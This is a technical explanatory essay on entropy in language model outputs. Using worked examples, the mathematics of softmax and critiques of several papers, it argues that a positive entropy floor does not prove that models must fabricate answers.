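# Entropy in language model outputs: whether a minimum of randomness makes fabrication unavoidable

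## What is the entropy of a model's output, and how does it make answers vary?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every fragment that might come next. The surrounding software picks one fragment, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how widely the probabilities spread over the possible fragments, and therefore how much chance can affect the pick.

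One argument is that entropy never falls to zero, so some randomness always remains in what a model writes, and some of what that randomness produces will be invented. If that is right, no amount of better training will stop models from making things up.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model with 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since the real date is in autumn. When false answers vary like this, the variation can seem to explain the errors.

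### Tokens, logits and sampling

The fragments are tokens: words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary that typically holds tens of thousands of them or more. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, give the usual informal definition of a language model, which is just a collection of next-token distributions, one for every text that could come before. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole answer:

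p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) · p(end | x, y₁ … yₙ)

The last factor is the probability of a special token that ends the text. (Without it, the product is the probability that an answer *begins* this way, which is a different thing.)

Each distribution comes out of raw scores. For every token i the network computes a number zᵢ, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

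pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. At a given temperature T, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. At T = 1, a token whose logit is 1.25 higher than another's is about 3.5 times as probable. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps and concentrates probability on the top token, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

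A decoding method then chooses the next token. Plain sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Truncation sampling sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, rescales the rest, and draws from those. A common variant, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, such as 0.9. The chosen token becomes part of the text, and every later distribution depends on it.

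### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token is −log pᵢ. A token with probability 1 has surprisal zero, and rarer tokens have more. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is easier to picture than nats. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, interpret it as the number of faces on a fair die that is as uncertain as the distribution. An entropy of 0.69 nats matches a fair coin flip, and 1.79 nats matches a roll of a six-sided die.

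People easily confuse entropy with log loss, also known as cross-entropy loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the two. A model's entropy is its average surprisal on text that it generates itself, while its log loss is its average surprisal on text that people wrote. Pretraining minimises log loss. A model can have low entropy and high log loss if it keeps producing a few phrases that people rarely write. Neither average measures whether the text is true.

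### Four birth years

Suppose someone asks a model for the birth year of a minor composer, and suppose for the moment that each year is a single token. The model's probability falls on four candidates. (The logits are one set of values that gives these probabilities at T = 1.)

| Year | Logit | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | False samples if this year is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 4.00 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 30% |
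| 1921 | 2.75 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 1917 | 1.83 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 92% |
| 1924 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 98% |

Weighting each surprisal by its probability gives an entropy of about 0.85 nats, equivalent to about 2.3 equally likely choices. Two independent samples agree with probability 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.08² + 0.02², which is about 0.54, so sampling alone makes the model give a different year about 46% of the time when the question is repeated.

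Only the last column uses the composer's actual birth year. Kalai and colleagues define a model's error rate as the total probability it puts on erroneous outputs. When there is one right answer, this is 1 minus the probability of that answer. (*hallucination scaling law* (2025), a post on a personal blog, writes the hallucination probability of a single token in this form.) If the composer was born in 1912, 30% of samples are false. If the year is 1921, 80% are false, and if it is 1908, which is not on the list, all of them are. The entropy is 0.85 nats and the disagreement rate is 46% in all three cases, because both depend only on the model's probabilities, while the error rate also depends on the actual year.

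Greedy decoding would return 1912 every time. The variation would be gone, and the answer would be always right or always wrong.

### What counts as a hallucination

False samples of this kind are called hallucinations. Definitions differ a little, but the simplest is fluent output that is false or unsupported. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates errors about the world from failures to stick to the user's instructions or the supplied text. It divides errors about the world into factual contradictions and factual fabrications. A contradiction conflicts with something on record, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A fabrication has no record to conflict with. The survey's example is a response claiming that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

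Under that scheme, a wrong birth year is a contradiction, because a real year exists. A looser usage applies "fabrication" to any invented detail, such as a date, a name or a reference. This usage suits the argument about entropy better, because that argument concerns details the model supplied without good evidence.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". An answer can sound confident even when the model's probabilities do not strongly favor it. The three birthdays were bare dates with no hedge, yet the model gave a different one each time, which suggests a distribution spread over many dates.

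### From one token to a whole answer

Most answers run to many tokens, and the chain rule for entropy connects the two scales. The entropy of a whole answer equals the entropy of its first token, plus the expected entropy of the second token given the first, plus the expected entropy of the third given the first two, and so on:

H(Y₁ … Yₙ | x) = H(Y₁ | x) + H(Y₂ | x, Y₁) + … + H(Yₙ | x, Y₁ … Yₙ₋₁)

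In the composer example, suppose that the vocabulary has no token for a whole year, so the model must write the first three digits and then the fourth. The first token is "191" with probability 0.78 (1912 and 1917 together) or "192" with probability 0.22, which has an entropy of 0.53 nats. After "191", the last digit is 2 or 7 with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, an entropy of 0.33 nats. After "192", it is 1 or 4 with probabilities 0.91 and 0.09, an entropy of 0.30 nats. The expected entropy of the second token is then 0.78 × 0.33 + 0.22 × 0.30, or about 0.32 nats, and the total is 0.53 + 0.32 = 0.85 nats, the same as before. Splitting the answer into different tokens changes how the entropy is divided among them but not the total.

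There are too many possible answers of a few hundred tokens to list, so researchers estimate the entropy from samples. Yang and colleagues add up the token entropies along each sampled answer. By the chain rule, the average of these sums approaches the entropy of the whole answer as the number of samples grows. Dividing by the length and taking the exponential gives what they call the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token.

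Yang and colleagues compared versions of Meta's open Llama models and found that alignment tuning (the later training that makes a model follow instructions and suit its users) divides the branching factor by 2 to 5 overall. The drop can be much larger at the start of an answer, for instance from 12 to 1.2. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.28 at temperature 0.6 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam.

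An effective 1.28 choices per token compounds to roughly 50 billion effective answers over 100 tokens (1.28¹⁰⁰). The model's full distribution is wider still, because these measurements use top-p sampling at 0.9, which drops the tail of the distribution before the entropy is calculated.

The treatment of the tail may also explain why two groups report opposite trends. Yang and colleagues saw the branching factor mostly fall as an answer went on. Cao and colleagues, who measured base models (models without alignment tuning), saw entropy per token rise with length. They hypothesize that a model sometimes draws a rare token, and that continuing from this unfamiliar context spreads out the later distributions. Top-p sampling removes many of those rare tokens before the draw. The two groups also used different tasks, so this explanation is likely but not established.

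### Different words, different claims

Most of the choices a model makes while writing concern phrasing, so fifty billion possible answers do not all differ in substance. Two answers can differ in every sentence and still agree on every fact.

Let the model state the composer's year in one of two ways, "The composer was born in 1912" or "The birth year is 1912", each with probability one half whatever the year. The entropy of the text rises by the entropy of a coin flip, from 0.852 to 1.545 nats. Two samples now differ as strings about 73% of the time. They still disagree about the year only 46% of the time, and the share of false samples has not moved at all. In general the entropy of the text splits into two parts:

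H(text) = H(claim) + H(wording | claim)

The left-hand side is the sum of the token entropies. The first term on the right is the relevant one for false claims. One established way to estimate it is semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before computing entropy. If a model becomes wordier, the left-hand side can increase even though its uncertainty about the year does not.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

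Even the entropy of the claim does not show whether anything is wrong, because a distribution can be wide for different reasons. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from variability in the data or the task, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, because no extra training data will let a model predict heads with a probability better than 50%. More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that is given text in a language rare in its training data.

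In language, aleatoric uncertainty mostly means that several continuations are acceptable. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes a model that has the answer to a question but still produces varied responses because the question is ambiguous or several phrasings are equally correct. *REAL Sampling* (2024), which proposes a method for adjusting truncation token by token, warns that when entropy is used to detect hallucinations, a high value can instead reflect multiple correct answers.

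If the four probabilities in the table belonged to four possible first words of a short story, the entropy would still be 0.85 nats and two samples would still disagree 46% of the time. No sample would be false, because a story has no single correct first word. In the composer example, exactly one year is correct, and the probability is spread over several years because the model lacks that information.

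Aleatoric uncertainty is not always harmless, however. A model that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads is correct, but if it gives the result of a particular unseen flip, it will be wrong half the time, and no training on past flips will help. The risk of hallucination therefore depends on whether the question has one right answer and whether the model has the information to give it.

Most factual questions have one right answer, which is why *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for missing knowledge on factual and mathematical questions and treats aleatoric effects there as negligible. It acknowledges that some ambiguity remains even in curated datasets. Two composers may share a name, for example. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) goes further and calls the split between aleatoric uncertainty and missing knowledge too crude for language models, partly because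 randomness in the prompting can get mixed up with the model's own lack of knowledge. That seems a fair criticism of how uncertainty is measured, but the distinction is still useful because it separates a request for a story, which has many acceptable answers, from a question about a birth year, which has one.

### The claim in four steps

Modest versions of the link between entropy and invention respect this distinction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that *when* a model lacks knowledge, as with rare facts, high-entropy sampling draws on tokens with weak evidence behind them and so raises the risk of fabrication. The stronger claim drops the "when". It starts from a property of probability distributions, and truth does not enter until the third step:

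1. The entropy of a model's next-token distribution has a positive minimum, an entropy floor.
2. Because of the floor, sampled answers vary.
3. Because sampled answers vary, some of them contain fabrications.
4. Training cannot remove the floor, so training cannot stop the fabrications.

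## Is there a positive minimum below which the entropy cannot fall?

Every language model has a positive minimum entropy, but it can be too small to matter. The term "entropy floor" can refer to two different things. One floor comes from the softmax function, which never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. This floor applies at every token, and its size depends on how far apart the logits can get. The other comes from human text, which is unpredictable in places, so a model that imitates the text perfectly is unpredictable there too. This text floor is well above zero on average, but it can vanish at the token where a fact appears.

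### Softmax and finite logits

Entropy is zero only when one token has probability 1. Softmax cannot produce that from finite logits, because every exponential is positive and so every token has some probability. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023) notes that a softmax probability reaches 1 only as its logit goes to infinity.

For one fixed model, the entropy has a positive minimum. The vocabulary is finite and the model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many prompts. The entropy is positive after each of them, so the lowest value is also positive. With infinitely many prompts, the entropy could be positive after every one and still get arbitrarily close to zero, as the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on does.

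The first step of the argument from entropy to fabrication therefore holds for each individual model. But the counting argument does not establish the size of the minimum or a floor that all models share. More training produces a different model, whose minimum may be lower. Quantifying the floor also requires the logit range R, the gap between the highest and lowest logits.

### The lowest entropy for a given logit range

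At temperature 1, a logit range of R means that the most probable token is at most e^R times as probable as the least probable one. The minimum entropy is that of the lowest-entropy distribution within this limit.

The definition of softmax lets one write the entropy as

H = log Z − z̄

where Z is the sum of exp(zᵢ) over the vocabulary and z̄ = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ is the average logit, weighted by probability. If one logit zᵢ rises slightly and the others stay put, the entropy changes at the rate

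∂H/∂zᵢ = pᵢ (z̄ − zᵢ)

Raising a logit that is already above the average lowers the entropy, and so does lowering a logit that is below it. (A logit exactly at the average sits at a peak, so moving it either way lowers the entropy.) As long as any token has a logit strictly between the top and the bottom of the range, some move will reduce the entropy further. At the minimum, therefore, k tokens sit at the top and the other V − k sit at the bottom. Setting the bottom logit to zero and the top logit to R gives

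H(k) = log(k·e^R + V − k) − R · k·e^R / (k·e^R + V − k)

The last step is to choose k. Treating k as a continuous number and setting the derivative to zero gives approximately k = (R − 1)·V / e^R. The real k must be a whole number of at least 1. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the results are:

| Logit range R | Largest ratio between two probabilities | Best k | Probability of each top token | Minimum entropy (nats) |
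|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 41 | 2.2% | 4.8 |
| 12 | 163,000 | 7 | 13% | 3.0 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 1 | 97% | 0.48 |
| 20 | 485 million | 1 | 99.98% | 0.0043 |
| 30 | 10.7 trillion | 1 | 99.999999% | 0.00000029 |

The lowest entropy at R = 10 needs 41 top tokens rather than one because the vocabulary is so large. A single top token would be 22,000 times as likely as each of the others, but the 99,999 others together would be about 4.5 times as likely as it. The top token would get 18% of the probability, the rest would be spread evenly over the other tokens, and the entropy would be 9.9 nats. Having 41 equally likely top tokens leaves less probability for the others. The 41 together hold 90%, and the entropy drops to 4.8 nats, equivalent to about 123 equally likely choices.

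By R = 20 the tail has almost no probability, and one top token is best. Sampling from that distribution would pick some other token about once in 4,850 draws. At R = 30 that would happen about once in 107 million draws, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the top token's probability to exactly 1.

Information theorists worked out the same minimum before anyone applied it to language models. Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro (2017), in *Bounds on the Entropy of a Function of a Random Variable*, derived a formula for the lowest entropy when only the ratio between the largest and smallest probabilities is known. With ρ = e^R, and in nats, it reads

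H ≥ log V − (ρ log ρ/(ρ − 1) − 1 − log(ρ log ρ/(ρ − 1)))

This gives 4.8 nats at R = 10, in agreement with the table, but at R = 20 it gives a negative number, which is uninformative because entropy is never negative. The formula in effect lets k be a fraction, and at R = 20 the ideal k would be 0.004 of a token. *Tight Bounds on the Rényi Entropy via Majorization* (Sason, 2018) shows how to compute the exact minimum for a finite number of outcomes, and this minimum stays positive at every range.

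Cruder formulas can suggest a minimum that is too low or too high. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that n logits between −B and B have an entropy of at least log n − 2B. Since R is at most 2B, this gives 1.5 nats at R = 10, which is a valid bound but far below the true minimum. *Relaxed-Responsibility Hierarchical Discrete VAEs* (2020) assumes that a single top token always gives the lowest entropy. This is true for wide ranges, where it leads to the approximation H ≈ (V − 1)(1 + R)·e^(−R), but not for narrow ones. At R = 10, the assumption would put the minimum at 9.9 nats, about twice the true value.

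### How wide the range gets

So whether the softmax floor matters depends almost entirely on R. A floor of 4.8 nats would be a serious obstacle to giving a definite answer, but a floor of 0.0000003 nats would not.

A model's probabilities show how wide its range must be at the least. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) derives the relation for attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens against one another, which also uses softmax. For one item among N to hold a probability of at least 1 − ε, the range must satisfy

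R ≥ log((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε)

With 100,000 tokens, 99% confidence takes a range of at least 16.1, and 99.9% takes at least 18.4. Each further nine costs about 2.3.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) reports that GPT-2 large, a small model by current standards, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document begins with "Donald". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its logit range in that context must be at least 14, which rules out a range as narrow as 10. The entropy would be 0.60 nats if the other 4% were spread evenly over all the remaining tokens, and 0.17 nats if a single token held all of it. The first figure is the maximum, so any floor on GPT-2 large's entropy can be no higher than 0.60 nats.

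Training tends to widen the range of logits. When the same token always follows a given context, the loss keeps falling as the gap between that token's logit and the others grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (2024) discusses a comparable result inside the network, where the entropy of attention has a lower bound that shrinks to zero as the relevant weights grow.

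Designers can prevent this. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a paper on classifiers that must withstand deliberately altered inputs, shows several ways to keep the optimal logits finite. Label smoothing trains the model towards a target slightly below 100%. Logit squeezing adds a penalty for large logits. A third method passes the raw scores through tanh, a function whose output always lies between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by a constant γ, so the range of the logits never exceeds 2γ. The designer's choice of γ then determines whether the minimum entropy is large enough to notice. With 100,000 tokens, γ = 5 would guarantee at least 4.8 nats at every token, while γ = 15 would guarantee only 0.0000003.

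Temperature also changes the range. Dividing every logit by the temperature divides the range by the same amount, so a model with a range of 10 at temperature 1 has a range of 20 at temperature 0.5. This lowers the minimum possible entropy under softmax from 4.8 nats to 0.0043 nats without retraining.

### The entropy of the text itself

A different argument for a floor starts from the training objective. Let p* be the distribution of the next token in human text after some context, and p̂ the model's distribution. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

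−Σᵢ p*ᵢ log p̂ᵢ = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p̂)

where KL(p* ‖ p̂) = Σᵢ p*ᵢ log(p*ᵢ / p̂ᵢ)

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's distribution differs from the text's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training can reduce the KL divergence but not H(p*), because H(p*) depends only on how people write. A model with the lowest possible loss would have the same distribution as the text, and therefore the same entropy.

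Suppose that after "She poured the tea into her", people write "cup" 60% of the time and "mug" 40% of the time. The entropy of the text is 0.67 nats. A model that assigns those same probabilities has a loss of 0.67 nats, the lowest possible. A model that assigns 90% to "cup" and 10% to "mug" has a loss of 0.98 nats, of which 0.31 is KL divergence. But its own entropy is 0.33 nats, about half that of the text.

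The entropy of the text sets a minimum for a model's loss, but it sets a minimum for the model's own entropy only if the model matches the text perfectly. A model can be more predictable than the people it learned from, though its log loss then gets worse. Developers often accept that, as with the alignment-tuned Llama models that Yang and colleagues measured, which have far fewer effective choices per token than their base versions.

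Researchers call the average of H(p*) over a whole body of text the irreducible loss. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody has p*. It is not even obvious what p* is. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, concede that the "true" distribution of natural language is not a clear notion, and use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. The usual way to estimate the irreducible loss is to train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a curve to their losses, for example

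L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that the fit supplies. As N and D grow, the last two terms fade and only E remains. E is an extrapolation to a model that nobody has built, so it moves with the choice of curve and with the runs that go into the fit. It also depends on the corpus and on the tokenizer, since a vocabulary of longer tokens packs more uncertainty into each one. (REAL Sampling, which the previous section introduced, extrapolates the entropy of an infinitely large model separately for each context.)

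### Why an average floor does not apply to a single question

Even an exact value of E would not determine how uncertain a model must be about any given fact. If the irreducible loss of a corpus averaged 1.8 nats per token, every token could have 1.8 nats of entropy, or 60% of tokens could have 3 nats and 40% could have none.

Real text is much closer to the uneven case. GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a 96% probability after "Donald", but Hewitt and colleagues found that top-p sampling with GPT-2 keeps more than ten thousand candidate words after the single word "The". An average entropy over both kinds of context doesn't describe either kind.

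Facts on which all sources agree can be highly predictable. In the composer example, if the year is a single token and people who write a year in this context always write 1912, then H(p*) at that token is zero, however high the average for the corpus is. The model that gives 1912 a probability of 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.36 nats there, all of which is KL divergence and therefore reducible.

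Some facts do appear where text is unpredictable. If half the web pages about the composer give the birth year as 1912 and half give 1921, a model that imitates the web perfectly will assign each year a probability of 50%. That entropy is irreducible under the training objective, though someone with the birth certificate could remove it. The minimum entropy of text depends on what people write, so disagreement between web pages raises it even when the truth is definite.

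### Why unsuitable tokens keep some probability

Neither floor explains why a real model gives noticeable probability to tokens that don't belong. Training could in principle push those tokens' logits very far down, and two lines of work offer reasons why it doesn't.

Hewitt and colleagues start from the loss. When a token appears in the training text, the loss on it is −log p̂, which grows without limit as p̂ approaches zero. Ruling a word out is therefore extremely costly if the word later turns up, while leaving it a sliver of probability costs very little. They suggest that this matters especially because models often go through their training text only once, so each update concerns text the model has not seen before. Their idealized picture is a mixture:

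p̂ = λ·p* + (1 − λ)·q

where q is nearly uniform over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1 (they mention 0.8 as an example of a lower limit).

How much entropy this adds depends heavily on λ. In a context where only one word is right, the text's entropy is zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a uniform q and λ = 0.8, the model's entropy is 2.7 nats. Each wrong word gets a probability of 1 in 250,000, but together they get 20%. If λ is 0.999 instead, the entropy is about 0.02 nats. Hewitt and colleagues assume the mixture to reason about sampling methods, and they do not prove that λ is bounded below 1. Their account gives good reason to expect leftover probability on wrong words, but it does not establish a minimum entropy.

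The softmax bottleneck is a more rigid constraint. Finlayson and colleagues explain that the network reduces the context to a list of d numbers, the hidden state h, just before softmax. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary, to get the logits. In the GPT-2 models they tested, d was roughly 700 to 1,200 and v was around 50,000. Because d is much smaller than v, the model cannot set all the logits independently.

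The precise statement concerns a table of log probabilities with one row per token and one column per context. The model's table is log softmax(WH), where H here stands for the matrix of hidden states and not for entropy. WH has rank at most d, meaning that d columns are enough to build all the others by adding and scaling, and the normalization in softmax adds at most 1. If A is the table for real text, and its rank is greater than d + 1, some error is unavoidable. A standard theorem on low-rank approximation gives the smallest possible total squared error as

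σ²_{d+2} + σ²_{d+3} + … + σ²_v

where the σ's are the singular values of A, in descending order.

Finlayson and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy model that has three tokens and a single number, h, as its hidden state. The tokens have weights of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. When h = 2.55, their probabilities are 33%, 50% and 17%. Suppose the true probabilities are 0%, 70% and 30%. The model cannot produce these, and the closest it can get, measured by log loss, is almost exactly 33%, 50% and 17%. It would then give the first token, which is never right, about twice the probability of the third, which is a good continuation.

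The toy model also shows that the bottleneck limits which combinations of probabilities a model can express, but does not set a positive minimum for entropy. At h = 100, the second token has a probability above 99.9999%, and the entropy is practically zero. However, the model cannot make the first token the most likely, because that token's weight lies between the other two.

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the bottleneck causes much trouble in practice by building a sampling method that rejects a token if the bottleneck could account for all of its probability. They had GPT-2 models continue 5,000 passages of web text and used MAUVE, an automatic measure, to score how closely the results resembled human writing. With settings close to greedy decoding, their method beat its ordinary counterpart at all four model sizes (89.6 against 87.1 for the largest). Taking more of the structure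 of W into account improved the scores further, which is the best evidence that the bottleneck itself was responsible.

Other comparisons were less impressive. No method was consistently best across model sizes when each used its best setting. Human judges preferred the new method by 43% to 38% in one comparison and by 48% to 47% in another. The theorem may also overstate the practical damage. It measures errors in log probability, so confusing one chance in a billion with one in a trillion counts as a large error, although it would almost never affect a sample. Finlayson and colleagues also acknowledge earlier work by Grivas and colleagues, who found that tokens that can never be the most probable, like the one in the toy model, are rare in trained models. The bottleneck does put some probability on wrong tokens, but the GPT-2 experiments don't show how much it does so in larger models.

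### The "randomness floor" study

One recent paper appears from its title to have measured an entropy floor directly. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, recorded next-token distributions from seven models over 31,200 generated texts, most of them about 500 tokens long. For each distribution he computed the Entropic Deviation:

ED = 1 − H / log V

ED is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and 1 when one token is certain, so it measures how far a distribution is from uniform. To see how much of that distance comes from the prompt, Hryszko measured ED on ordinary prompts, such as news articles and computer code, and on nearly meaningless ones (empty strings, random characters, and nonsense syllables such as "bla mup ziq fon"). For three models with the transformer architecture that most language models use (Gemma-2 27B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama-3.3 70B), the average ED was about 0.34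 on ordinary prompts and 0.30 on meaningless ones, so their distributions stayed well away from uniform even when the prompt gave them almost no information.

The abstract describes this as "a structural lower bound on randomness", but a lower bound on ED is an upper bound on randomness, because a higher ED means a lower entropy. If ED never fell below 0.30, the entropy could never rise above 70% of log V. For Llama-3.3 70B, with 128,000 tokens, that would be about 8.3 nats out of a possible 11.8. The argument about fabrication depends instead on a limit to how certain a model can be. That would require ED to stay some distance below 1, which the study does not show.

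The 0.30 figure is not a strict ceiling either, because it is an average over many tokens, and a high enough temperature will bring any finite set of logits arbitrarily close to uniform. In Hryszko's data, the ED of Mamba2, which uses a different architecture called a state space model, fell from 0.80 at temperature 0.7 to 0.44 at temperature 1.3.

The spread of the values is even stronger evidence against an entropy floor. Within a single text, the transformers' ED had a standard deviation of about 0.44. A quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.30 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.46, and only if 30% of tokens are at exactly 1 and the rest at exactly 0. Taken at face value, the transformers' ED was therefore close to 1, and their entropy close to 0, at roughly three tokens in ten.

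The other seven in ten are hard to take at face value, though, because they would have to be close to uniform over more than 100,000 tokens. Even on Wikipedia excerpts, Llama's average ED of 0.337 works out at 7.8 nats per token, or about 2,400 equally likely choices each time. Mudumbai and Bell (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, argue that the average surprisal of a long model-generated text should settle near the average entropy of the model's token distributions. At 7.8 nats per token, the output should be nearly incoherent. Yang and colleagues found the equivalent of only 1.28 equally likely choices per token for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B. Their lower temperature and truncated tail would explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of nearly two thousand.

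The temperature results are also strange. Raising the temperature flattens any fixed set of unequal logits, yet the transformers' ED hardly changed between 0.7 and 1.3, and it rose slightly on ordinary prompts. The change could be small because Hryszko computed ED before applying the temperature, which would then affect ED only through the tokens the model picked. Or a recording fault may have left many positions with blank or identical logits, which would look perfectly uniform at every temperature. Hryszko lists averaging over token positions as a limitation, and he has released the data, so plotting ED for individual tokens should show which explanation is right.

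## Does a positive entropy floor prove that a model will fabricate?

A positive entropy floor proves that a model which samples its tokens will sometimes pick one other than the most probable, not that it will fabricate. Softmax has no bearing on whether that token makes the text false. Several authors have tried to prove mathematically that entropy leads to falsehood, but they either leave truth out of the mathematics or introduce it as an assumption.

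### Lee's argument

Minhyeok Lee made one of the most explicit attempts in 2023, in an article for the journal *Mathematics*. He defines hallucination as the generation of low-probability tokens that are implausible in context, inconsistent with the real world, and far from what the prompt and the true distribution would lead one to expect. His measure of the model's uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token distribution. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

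1. When the prompt does not settle what comes next, the leading tokens have similar probabilities (Assumption 6). The model must take the most probable one even if its lead is tiny, which may produce an implausible token (Proposition 4).
2. When a model generates a low-probability token, its entropy is high (Lemma 1).
3. Even a well-trained model therefore has a nonzero probability of hallucinating (Proposition 5).
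4. Entropy is the main driver of hallucinated tokens (Assumption 8), so hallucination correlates strongly with entropy (Lemma 2).
5. If a ratio R is above 1, one hallucinated token makes the next more likely (Theorem 3).

Lee's definition of a hallucination requires low probability, so a false answer that the model gives with 99% probability doesn't count as one. Some of the link between hallucination and improbable tokens is therefore true by definition.

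The proof of Proposition 4 mixes up two decoding methods. It begins with a model that samples from its distribution and ends with one that must take the top token. Lee adds that the model may select a token slightly less probable than the best one, but that is impossible if it must take the top token. The two methods can have very different error rates, as the composer example showed.

In Lemma 1, Lee confuses surprisal with entropy, concluding from a single low-probability token that the whole distribution must have high entropy. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and draws the second. The surprisal of that draw is 4.6 nats, but the entropy of the distribution is 0.056 nats, because the model was almost certain to draw the first.

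The lemma can be repaired by restating it as a tendency over many contexts. Entropy is the average surprisal of a model's own draws, so surprising tokens tend to come from high-entropy distributions. (The covariance between surprisal and entropy equals the variance of the entropy across contexts, which is never negative.) The repaired lemma is true, but it describes only the tokens' probabilities and implies nothing about whether the tokens are false.

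The conclusion of Proposition 5 is true, but it already follows from softmax, which gives every token, including false ones, a nonzero probability whether or not the context is ambiguous. That probability may be only one in 107 million, as it was for a logit range of 30. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar point about a different family of impossibility proofs. It defines a hallucination probability over a distribution of prompts and argues that a suitable training algorithm and dataset can make this probability arbitrarily small, even if some hallucination is inevitable.

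Lee assumes (Assumption 8) that entropy mainly drives hallucination, which is the claim that needed proving. Lemma 2 only restates this assumption as a correlation. The correlation might well exist. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, test the link by looking at how token entropies are distributed within an answer as well as at their average. That is a sensible way to study a correlation, but it can't show that positive entropy forces errors.

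Theorem 3 has the same problem as Lemma 2. R is the probability of a hallucinated token right after another hallucinated token, divided by its usual probability. R above 1 means, by definition, that a hallucinated token makes another more likely to follow, so the theorem gives no reason to expect this effect. Lee also assumes that hallucinations at neighboring positions are independent given the context (Assumption 9). If that context stops before the first of the two tokens, independence makes R exactly 1 in any one context. If it includes the first token, the context already fixes whether that token was a hallucination, so the assumption is trivially true.

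### Creativity as entropy

Lee defines creativity as H / log V, the entropy divided by its maximum. This is 1 minus the Entropic Deviation that Hryszko measured. A model that drew tokens uniformly from its vocabulary would write gibberish but get a perfect creativity score.

He then assumes that hallucination can enhance creativity, and concludes that creativity is higher where there is hallucination. He offers the idea of an ideal balance between the two only as a conjecture, and his own calculation gives it little support. He combines prediction error and creativity into one score, weighted by α, and finds that its second derivative with respect to α is zero everywhere. With the model held fixed, the score is then a straight line in α. Unless that line is flat, its best value is at one end of the range, not at a balance point in the middle.

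*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* has a section on the same theme. It describes low temperatures, roughly 0.1 to 0.5, as giving repetitive but mostly accurate text, and temperatures of 1 to 2 as giving diverse text with frequent hallucinations. About entropy it asserts, without a proof, the conditional link to fabrication from the first section. Then it posits a law:

A + α·C = κ

A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is a positive weight and κ is the model's total capacity. Differentiating gives dA = −α·dC, so every gain in creativity reduces accuracy.

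The differentiation is correct, but the equation has no derivation, and the composer example contradicts it. If the true year is 1921, greedy decoding is never right, while sampling is right 20% of the time at temperature 1 and 26% at temperature 2, counting only the four listed years, so accuracy rises with variety. If the true year is 1912, accuracy falls from 100% to 70% and then to 49%, much as the equation would suggest. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on whether the top answer is true, and the equation has no term for that.

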